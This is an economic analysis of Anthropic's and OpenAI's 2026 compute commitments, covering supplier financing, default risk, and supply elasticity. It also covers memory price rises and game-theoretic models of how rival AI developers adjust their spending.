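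The draft lists the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, while the October prospectus lists them at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. These may well be the same leases, since repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly payments at 9% interest would take about $161 billion. The split between purchases and leases in the November total of $895.4 billion is less clear. National Law Review puts purchase commitments at $313.8 billion in one sentence and $320 billion in the next. The rest, which is most of the total, presumably consists of leases and contracts that had not yet begun by the end of September.

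#### How much construction the minimums support

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the firmest evidence of what Anthropic's contracts lead others to build. At the October amounts, spread evenly over each contract, they total about $34 billion a year. If the cloud companies charge no more than Epoch AI's modelled cost, that pays for about 4 gigawatts, which would cost $155 billion to build. At the higher prices OpenAI paid in 2025, it pays for 2.5 gigawatts, which would cost about $97 billion to build. These construction costs equal 13 to 21% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, but the construction will take several years and some is already finished.

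The full total of $895.4 billion would support much more. Anthropic owes about half of it, $447.5 billion, by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The rest of that half would average $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Using a different method, Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything.

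Anthropic's compute expenses were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion a year at that pace. The $69.8 billion in payments due over the following year was nearly 1.8 times that annual rate and slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter pace. Some of the payments may be deposits for later capacity, which would make compute expenses grow more slowly than the payments.

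### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its totals come from executives, investors and outside analysts. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The sum appears to have included plans at different stages, from signed cloud contracts to the Nvidia letter of intent. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030.

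The second figure is less than half the first, but it covers a shorter period. The first averages $175 billion a year over eight years. The second averages $120 billion a year if the count begins in 2026, about a third less. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, so reaching the second figure would still mean spending almost $140 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

Two higher totals, of about $750 billion and $856 billion, appeared in July 2026, but they do not necessarily mean that OpenAI had reversed the February cut. A total of signed contracts can exceed a spending target for 2030 because it can include payments due after 2030 or capacity that OpenAI may decline. Bernstein, the broker, counted $614 billion in contracts it could identify.

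Three suppliers account for most of the known contracts. OpenAI has valued its partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The following month it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, and in February 2026 it expanded that contract by $100 billion over eight years. These total more than $688 billion, which exceeds Bernstein's total, so Bernstein must have valued at least one of them lower or counted a shorter period. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has also changed since it was signed.

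In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX expect to share the costs, according to Reuters. OpenAI will rent some of the sites from Oracle, so adding the $500 billion to the cloud contracts would count some capacity twice.

The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. Oracle is therefore building capacity that OpenAI doesn't yet have the revenue to pay for. If the contract's full $300 billion were in Oracle's $553 billion backlog, OpenAI would account for 54% of it. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or some $280 billion.

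Similar shares carry different risks for Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft earns enough from its other businesses to pay for much of its construction, and it can use spare chips for its own services. Oracle relies far more on borrowing. A change in OpenAI's plans would probably affect Oracle's construction sooner and more than Microsoft's.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Many of the companies that sell capacity and chips to Anthropic have also invested in it or lent it money. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint. Together with the $15 billion of financing described earlier, these investments would equal 44% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock while supplying capacity worth more than $20 billion.

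Broadcom's support is tied most closely to its own sales. Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. In effect, Broadcom can lend Anthropic the money to lease Broadcom equipment. Google has offered up to $20 billion of financing, which brings the three suppliers' offers to a total of up to $77 billion.

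Critics object that the supplier in such an arrangement is partly funding its own sales. The revenue raises its share price, and the higher share price helps it invest more. The resulting backlog overstates independent demand. If investors lost confidence in AI, the developer could lose its funding and the supplier its revenue at the same time.

Anthropic's accounts give the objection little support so far. As thezvi points out, by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion of capital and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used up less than $10 billion from all its investors, including suppliers, since its founding. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was $33.2 billion and its compute bill was $18.8 billion, so customers rather than suppliers have been paying for most of the chips.

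Some of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude while competing with Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes, and relationships with the three brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic depends on these suppliers' sales channels, but the businesses that buy Claude there spend their own money.

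The larger payments are still to come, and suppliers have increased their support ahead of them. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside it. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the combined $107.3 billion. Part of the money from the public offering went to selling shareholders, so the suppliers' share of the new money that reached Anthropic was higher.

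A second reply to the critics is that the money pays for chips and buildings, which owners can rent to someone else if the first customer fails. The market of late 2026 supported this. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, about half of its compute bill, and paid much more for it than under its multi-year contracts. An owner with spare Nvidia chips that quarter would have had little trouble finding another customer.

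Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's processors, because fewer customers have software that runs on them. Broadcom's guarantee is meant to reassure lenders about that risk. If Anthropic stops paying under the $63 billion deal, the lenders sell the equipment, and if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom pays the difference. With $50 billion outstanding, for instance, Broadcom would guarantee $36.25 billion. If the equipment sold for $25 billion, Broadcom would pay $11.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom would lose at most about $43 billion, if the equipment were worth nothing.

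The guarantee makes construction easier to finance because lenders can rely partly on Broadcom's stronger credit. It also moves the risk to another company in the same business. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The most likely cause of an Anthropic default is a general fall in demand for AI, which would also lower the resale value of TPUs and hurt Broadcom's other sales. An owner's ability to re-let its chips in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that it could re-let them during such a fall.

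Supplier finance also makes it harder to tell who caused the construction. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs these arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large customers in similar ways. If Broadcom would have backed another buyer in Anthropic's place, competition between chip companies explains some of the construction better than Anthropic's spending does. Anthropic told investors that raising money through the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment, which suggests that suppliers' money had influenced which chips it leased, and perhaps how many.

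### Where the chain can break

A take-or-pay clause protects a supplier if a customer needs less capacity than expected, but much less if the customer runs out of money. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some chance of default even though the company has more than $130 billion in the bank.

That cash would cover nearly two years of payments at the first year's rate, not counting revenue or other costs. Payments from late 2027 to 2030 would be harder to cover, averaging $116 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second, according to Observer. At the third-quarter ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue to make those payments, roughly three times its pace that quarter. Revenue had grown twelvefold over the previous year, so a threefold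 rise by 2028 or 2029 is well within reach if growth slows but doesn't stop.

A shortfall would also raise the cost of credit. The notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses revenue targets in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Amazon's credit line closes thirty months after Anthropic's listing, in May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' reading of Amazon's quarterly report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. According to the same account, the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity, so a delay in construction would also delay the money.

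Higher interest rates can stop a project even if its customer is still paying. Seven yearly payments of $1 billion are worth $5.3 billion today at 7.5% interest, but only $4.4 billion at 13%. At the higher rate, a builder with the same contract could borrow about a sixth less against it, and would have to put in more of its own money, charge higher rent or build a smaller site. Oracle and the specialist builders are more exposed to this than Google or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction out of profits.

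Most of Anthropic's contracts are hard to cancel, though SpaceX's capacity is a large exception. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to correct it, and the Amazon contract has a similar exception. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except after a default. Anthropic and a supplier can still agree to change a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in April 2026, and a supplier may accept smaller payments over a longer period rather than force its largest customer into default.

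If a contract falls through after the owner has spent most of the money, the world loses little computing capacity, because the owner will accept a lower rent to keep the chips running. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030. Some of that money will pay for buildings and chips that suppliers will have installed by then. The rest is for capacity that nobody has started to build, which suppliers can still cancel at little cost.

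## Whether an extra order adds capacity or takes it from others

When a developer orders more computing capacity than suppliers had planned for, suppliers may build more, or the price may rise until other buyers buy less. Usually some of each happens, and the mix depends on the price elasticities of supply and demand. When the price rises by 1%, the elasticity of supply (e) is the percentage by which supply rises, and the elasticity of demand (n) is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases.

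### How much of an order is new

Suppose suppliers deliver a quantity Q each year, and one buyer's demand rises by D at the old price. The price goes up by a fraction p. Suppliers then deliver an extra e × p × Q, and buyers give up n × p × Q. The price settles when those two amounts add up to the order:

D = (e + n) × p × Q

Solving for p gives p = D / ((e + n) × Q), and multiplying that by e × Q gives the rise in the total:

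added capacity = D × e / (e + n)

The formula is approximate and most accurate for orders that are small relative to the market. The table shows its results for a hypothetical market that delivers 10 million H100e a year, in which one developer orders an additional 1 million.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Demand elasticity (n) | Price rise | New capacity (H100e) | Taken from other buyers (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
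| 0.2 | 1 | 8.3% | 167,000 (17%) | 833,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.3% | 667,000 (67%) | 333,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 500,000 (50%) | 500,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 9.5% | 48,000 (5%) | 952,000 |

The percentage in the fourth column is the ratio introduced earlier, the change in the sector's capacity divided by the change in the developer's own. It assumes that rivals respond only to the price and don't buy more for strategic reasons.

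These elasticities are illustrative. A value of 1 for n describes buyers with fixed budgets, who buy about 10% less when the price rises by 10%. The largest cloud companies have not behaved that way. In April 2026, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion investment to higher prices for memory and other components, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft сообщила о росте капзатрат до $190 млрд*. Microsoft enlarged its budget instead of buying less, which suggests a value well below 1. When buyers respond so little to price, new capacity meets a larger part of an extra order, but the price has to rise a lot before any of them gives up capacity.

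The memory market gives a rough idea of supply elasticity over a few months. DRAM is the main working memory of computers, and AI chips need a form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's average DRAM prices rose about 40% and its revenue rose 43%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Its sales volume therefore grew by only about 2%, which gives an elasticity of 0.05 (2% divided by 40%), the value in the last row of the table. Micron, the third-largest maker, raised prices by 17% while its volume fell by 4%. These ratios are not proper estimates, because a maker's volume also depends on its stocks and on decisions made years earlier, but they suggest that even 0.2 is a high estimate for a single quarter.

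### Why supply responds more over time

Supply elasticity grows with time because the stages of the supply chain take different amounts of time to expand. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
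| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A developer can rent chips within days only because they are already running or ready to run, so renting by itself adds nothing to the world's total computing capacity. Buying chips adds to the total if factories can make more of them. Otherwise, it moves the buyer ahead of someone else in the queue.

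The longer waits are for physical work. Upgrading a chip factory requires machines largely from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Engineers then need months to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. Some builders are much faster than the table implies. xAI finished Colossus, a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, although one to two years is typical. Epoch AI thinks very large data centres may take as little as a year, because builders can work on several buildings at once and open them in phases. But Meta's Hyperion site may take four or five years.

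A three-month price rise can speed up deliveries and bring idle equipment into use, while a three-year rise can pay for new data centres and factory upgrades. A new chip factory needs buyers who will still want its output in five years.

Suppliers can add a little capacity in the short run by working faster. Microsoft cut the time between receiving new chips and putting them in service by nearly 20% in its largest regions during early 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. If installation normally takes three months, that saves about 18 days. With the world stock of chips tripling every year, the same improvement everywhere would raise the number of chips in service at any date by 5 to 6%, though owners can make that gain only once.

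### What limited supply in 2026

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit AI chip production. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory stacks closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. The forecast assumed that packaging capacity would double each year but that newer chips would be about 1.2 times harder to package, leaving growth of roughly 1.65 times a year. It made the same assumption for HBM. It did not expect a shortage of silicon for the processors before 2028, since in 2023 AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

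AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would slightly more than double during 2025, to 18 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that it tripled, to 20 million. The comparison is rough because the two sources define the unit differently and start from different totals, but suppliers probably expanded faster than AI 2027 forecast.

By the autumn of 2026, Samsung had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it expects to make in 2027, and SK hynix had effectively promised its output through 2029, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. SK hynix's head of HBM sales told analysts that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. If a customer accounting for 15% of those requests withdrew, the remaining requests would still be more than 1.7 times the supply, and the company would sell just as much. Customers often ask for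 more than they need during a shortage, so real demand probably exceeds supply by less than these figures suggest.

An order for one kind of AI memory can reduce the supply of another, because HBM competes for factory space with DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. In Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than the HBM of the time in early 2026, and that makers might then shift production towards it. But makers of server memory can't switch all their production to whatever is scarcest. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research, lists three obstacles: component supplies, packaging and testing capacity, and the limited flexibility of the production process.

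Memory makers can also take capacity from phones and personal computers. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that manufacturers were assigning both their most advanced production and their new capacity to servers and HBM (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). This shift adds to the AI sector's computing capacity even if the world makes no more memory, so supply is more elastic for AI companies than for memory buyers as a whole. But TrendForce expected data centres to take 70% of all memory chips made in 2026 (Clubic, *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale*). Even if they took the other 30%, their supply would rise by only 43%, less than a typical year's growth in AI computing.

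Chip designers may respond by using less memory per chip. Nvidia was reportedly considering 8 layers of HBM instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra processor, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each processor would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more processors. Capacity in H100-equivalents, which measure only peak speed, would rise by up to half. Useful work would rise by less, because many AI tasks depend on memory.

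#### Late data centres

Power and construction delay capacity even after a buyer has signed a contract and secured funding. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against its forecast of more than $50 billion. The late deliveries by outside providers mentioned earlier held the figure down. According to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, these providers rent out AI chips as a service, and Microsoft lowered its annual forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion. Mint mentions electricity shortages and local opposition as obstacles across the industry but doesn't say that either caused these delays.

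Microsoft's new capacity was delayed despite strong demand, with revenue from Azure, its cloud business, growing 48% over the year. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects much of the late capacity in the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, a specialist cloud company, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027. A developer placing a new order with such companies that autumn would have competed for the same sites, electricians and grid connections.

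### What the price of a GPU-hour reveals

The hourly price of renting a graphics processor (GPU, the most common kind of AI chip) had risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI discussed it in May. Epoch AI calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the most likely culprits", because both were growing faster than the industry and signing large contracts. This judgement is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. It doesn't separate the two developers' effects from each other or from other demand, which may have included a surge in the use of openly available models such as DeepSeek's.

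By the same formula, unplanned demand equal to 0.30 × (e + n) of the market would raise the price by 30%. With e at 0.2 and n at 1, that is 36% of the market. OpenAI used about 11% of the working stock at the end of 2025, so to cause the whole rise alone, it would have had to suddenly want additional compute equal to more than three times what it already used. If e were 0.05 and n were 0.25, extra demand equal to 9% of the market would be enough, and OpenAI or Anthropic might have caused the rise alone. Attributing a price rise to one buyer therefore requires better estimates of the elasticities.

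Developers may also influence rental prices more than one would expect from their share of all chips. Owners use many chips themselves or rent them out on long contracts, so only the rest are available at short notice. A purchase as large as Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 could raise the price of those remaining chips considerably without changing how many chips factories produce that quarter.

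### Memory prices and OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix as part of Stargate (OpenAI, 2025). The two makers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, and a wafer start is one disc entering production. This could be a production target rather than a purchase, but Digitimes reports that OpenAI wanted a long-term supply of up to 900,000 wafers a month and that both makers confirmed the figure.

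Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* explains the source of the widely repeated 40% figure. World DRAM capacity was 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected it to grow 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. Stargate's 900,000 wafers a month would be 40% of that. However, the news aggregator Particle News describes the 900,000 as a projected need towards 2029. If capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.1 million wafers a month by then, and the share would be 29%. Faster expansion, which the agreements were meant to encourage, would lower the share further.

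OpenAI signed only letters of intent for this memory. Such letters come before a formal agreement and are not legally binding, as Kotaku points out. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* adds that they didn't require anyone to deliver or receive any chips.

In March 2026, Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026) gave a more specific volume. It relayed a Korean newspaper's report, based on unnamed sources, that Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM in the second half of the year for OpenAI's first processor of its own design. If a wafer yields 300 to 500 usable memory chips of 24 gigabits each (a rough assumption), this would take 11,000 to 19,000 wafers a month, or 1 to 2% of the 900,000. OpenAI's total use of memory is much larger, because the Nvidia chips it rents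 also contain HBM, which Nvidia orders.

*Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Samsung extended their relationship in September 2026 to custom chips and next-generation memory. Sam Altman met executives of both memory makers in South Korea that autumn, but neither announced a new supply agreement, according to TechRadar.

#### What happened to prices

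Memory prices rose sharply soon after the letters. By 30 October 2025 TrendForce had raised its forecast for growth in ordinary DRAM contract prices in the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual rise was 45–50%. In February 2026 TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90–95% for the first quarter. Prices then rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to ITHome. UDN's *DRAM 第4季漲價風暴將起 合約價估季增逾五成、CSP 帶頭喊買* and *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* show that the industry's quarterly DRAM revenue went from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to more than $192.6 billion a year later. Output could not have grown nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from prices.

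Given the timing, OpenAI's letters of intent may well have contributed to the rise in memory prices. A buyer who reads that 40% of world output might go to one project has a reason to order early and keep more in stock, which raises prices even if the project never takes delivery. Clubic reports that a typical 32-gigabyte memory kit went from €139 to more than €340 at one French retailer within weeks, and that buyers treated the letters like firm orders.

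TrendForce attributed the October revision to data-centre expansion by cloud companies in general. By late November it had found that makers' stocks were mostly exhausted, so further demand raised prices. Extra orders from several North American cloud companies were again the main cause of rising contract prices in the third quarter of 2026. Manufacturers had also begun moving production towards servers and HBM before the letters. Micron closed its consumer brand Crucial in December 2025 to concentrate on AI customers. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged that decision but can hardly have caused it alone.

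OpenAI's cutbacks in early 2026 provide a partial test. After lowering its spending target in February, the company closed its video tool Sora and cancelled an extension of a Texas data centre with Oracle. The Telegraph claimed that these cuts had lowered memory prices, but PC Gamer checked several retail products in *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices* and found mixed results. One 32-gigabyte kit had fallen from $410 to $370, while the price of another had risen and fallen since February. Clubic instead linked that March's fall of about 7% in retail prices to a Google paper on a method that can reduce AI models' memory needs by a factor of up to six.

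Contract prices then rose by about another 80% in the second quarter. If OpenAI's plans had been the main thing keeping them up, prices should have fallen or at least levelled off. The rise makes it unlikely that one buyer's letters explain the whole shortage. OpenAI may still have had some influence, because growth elsewhere, including at Anthropic, could have hidden a real effect.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

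Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026 is a much clearer case. Anthropic gained exactly the capacity that SpaceXAI gave up, so the world total didn't immediately change and the earlier ratio was zero.

Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium. The chips in Colossus 1 were already running, so paying for them did not itself add capacity to the sector. Anthropic's compute bill roughly doubled to $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and anyone who judged the sector's growth by that increase would have overestimated it.

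Even so, the rental may have increased the total amount of computation, if SpaceXAI had left some of the chips idle and Anthropic used them around the clock for its customers. It could also add capacity later, because Anthropic's payments could help fund SpaceX's planned expansion of Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents. But SpaceX might have found the money elsewhere, and it still has to get the chips from the same factories as everyone else.

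### How diversion can become addition

Chipmakers expand their factories because they expect high prices to last or because customers promise to buy. An order that takes nearly all its chips from other buyers in the first year may therefore be part of the reason chipmakers build a new factory in the fifth. A good deal of evidence from the memory industry supports this argument.

Prices in 2026 gave makers the money and the motive to expand. Altman predicted that each maker would earn around $100 billion of free cash flow in a year, TechRadar reports. By December, TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing as manufacturers added capacity and moved to more advanced production processes. Several cloud companies had signed multi-year supply agreements, and price caps in such agreements covered nearly half of all purchases. A cap limits what the maker earns during the shortage, but a guaranteed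 volume protects it if demand falls before a new factory has paid for itself.

*삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) reports a larger arrangement, a memorandum that Samsung and Broadcom signed in July 2026 covering at least $200 billion of business by 2030. It includes HBM for Broadcom's AI chips, processor manufacturing, and advanced packaging. Because Broadcom supplies chips to several developers, such an arrangement can combine enough of their demand to justify a factory. However, a memorandum leaves Samsung with more risk than a binding purchase would.

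The delay can make an order's early effect on world supply much smaller than its later effect. Suppose a developer permanently raises its yearly purchases by 1 million H100e, n is 1, and e is 0.2 for the first four years and 2 from the fifth. The order adds about 167,000 H100e to world supply in each of the first four years. From the fifth year on, it adds about 667,000 a year, or two-thirds of the extra purchases, which is as much as in the first four years combined. Someone who measured the effect after twelve months would conclude that five-sixths of the extra purchases had been taken from other buyers, but over ten years nearly half would be new supply.

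The long-run share could still be lower than two-thirds, because buyers also adapt over time by training smaller models, using memory more efficiently or designing chips that need less of it. If n and e both rose to 2, only half of each later year's purchases would be new. Memory makers also remember cutting prices in recent years to clear unsold stock. In January 2026 TrendForce described their approach to output as disciplined, and in April Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Despite high prices, manufacturers were not yet expanding quickly enough to close that gap.

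One developer's order also matters less to a manufacturer's decision to build when many others want the same output. A memory maker with requests for twice its production has reason to build whether or not OpenAI or Anthropic is among its customers. A developer has the most influence when it guarantees purchases further ahead than others will, because the maker has to judge demand in the years after the factory opens rather than current orders. If a guarantee signed at the end of 2026 led a manufacturer to build a leading-edge factory from scratch, the first additional chips would probably arrive in 2030 or 2031.

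## How rivals respond when one developer spends more or less

Rivals respond to each other as well as to price, but the supply formula includes only their response to price. A company that sees a competitor ordering more chips may order more to keep up, or it may decide the market is becoming too crowded to be worth the money.

### A two-firm model

Suppose two firms each spend a fixed amount plus r times what the other spends:

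x₁ = a₁ + r × x₂

x₂ = a₂ + r × x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, and a₁ and a₂ are the fixed amounts. The letter r now measures how strongly each firm responds to the other and has nothing to do with interest rates. Adding the equations and solving for the total gives:

x₁ + x₂ = (a₁ + a₂) / (1 − r)

If the first firm decides to spend an extra dollar, total spending rises by 1 / (1 − r) dollars, or $1.43 when r is 0.3. The second firm responds by adding 30 cents, the first responds to that by adding another 9 cents, and the increases keep shrinking until the first firm has added about $1.10 in all and the second about 33 cents. When r is −0.3, the second firm ends up cutting about 33 cents, so the total rises by only 77 cents.

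In this model, the ratio from earlier sections (the change in the sector's total spending divided by the change in the developer's own) is 1 + r, or 1.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. When supply is tight, part of the extra spending only raises prices. In the earlier example where about 17% of an order became new capacity, an order for 1 million H100e that led rivals to want another 300,000 would add about 217,000 to world supply, compared with 167,000 without their response.

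Small responses add up when there are many firms. If five firms each spent 5 cents more for every extra dollar the other four combined spent, one firm's extra dollar would raise the total by $1.25. At 25 cents, the increases would never stop on their own, so the firms could keep responding that strongly only until they ran out of money or chips.

### Why a rival might follow or hold back

Fear of falling behind makes r positive. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as being in an arms race to defend a cloud market worth about $250 billion, which AI could enlarge or threaten. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls part of the cloud companies' capex defensive, because a company that doesn't build may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. A cloud company might therefore respond to a rival's new data centre by building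 its own, even if it expects the site to earn little.

Lower expected returns make r negative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also gives a payback test, in which yearly AI revenue has to cover the investment divided by its useful life, the running costs, and the cost of capital on the money invested. For example, a $10 billion site that lasts five years, costs $0.5 billion a year to run, and has an 8% cost of capital would need yearly revenue of $3.3 billion ($2 billion + $0.5 billion + $0.8 billion). If a rival's expansion pushes down prices, and expected revenue falls from $3.5 billion to $3.1 billion, the site is no longer worth building.

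A large bond sale for one developer's data centres can also make borrowing more expensive for other developers, because lenders and funds usually limit how much they put into one industry. AI already accounts for nearly half of investment-grade bond issuance and 87% of venture capital funding, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

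There is also reason to expect r to be close to zero. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes AI investment as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each large firm does best by investing heavily whatever the others do. If that's right, all the firms spend heavily at once, but an extra billion from one of them doesn't change the others' plans.

#### What the formal models find

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models firms competing for a few dominant positions. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much where demand is less responsive to price. They overinvest because each firm wants to win a share that would otherwise go to another.

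A textbook contest between two firms shows that such over-investment can occur without rivals matching each other's increases. Suppose each firm's share of a $100 billion prize equals its share of total spending. If its rival spends y billion dollars, a firm does best by spending √(100y) − y billion. If both follow this rule, each spends $25 billion. If one then raises its spending to $36 billion or cuts it to $16 billion, the other's best choice falls slightly, to $24 billion. So r is about zero around the starting point, although the firms together spend $50 billion competing for a prize that their spending doesn't enlarge. With five equal firms, if one spent an extra dollar, the other four would together cut their spending by about 71 cents.

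If both firms in this contest came to believe the prize was worth $400 billion, each would spend $100 billion, without either reacting to the other.

A firm's response also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers as dividing their investment among abilities such as maths and coding to win as many comparisons with competitors' models as they can. If the win rate w follows the S-shaped logistic curve often used for such comparisons, the gain from a small improvement is proportional to w × (1 − w). That is 0.25 for a developer that wins half its comparisons and 0.16 for one that wins 20% or 80%. So a leader has more reason to invest when a follower catches up. But if one of two equal developers pulls ahead and wins 80% of their comparisons, the other's incentive to invest falls by about a third.

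Older research on innovation races is also mixed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which monopolists outspend rivals to keep them out, and work by Doraszelski in which trailing firms sometimes invest to catch up. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) describes a study of British firms in which Aghion and colleagues found the most innovation where competitors were nearly level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had fairly similar computing capacity at the end of 2025, which makes matching increases or cuts in spending more likely among them than between any of them and a much smaller developer.

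*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a paper mainly about renewable energy, finds that competition can lead AI developers to stop at a lower capability than a monopolist would. In its extended model, two developers each choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices. The compute needed rises at least in proportion to capability, and usually faster. Competition lowers the return to further improvement, partly because the developers have to share the market. Revenue may also rise less steeply with capability when both are improving. Each developer therefore gives more weight to the cost of energy when choosing how capable to make its AI.

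Gui and Dai find that this restraint disappears when the potential market is large enough, because both developers still earn enough to push to the frontier. In one calibration, the threshold is $170.5 billion. They consider a market that large plausible because American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025, though investment is a poor guide to what customers will eventually pay. They compare one developer with two, so their result doesn't measure r directly, but it suggests that rivals discourage each other's spending in a moderately sized market and have little effect on it in a very large one.

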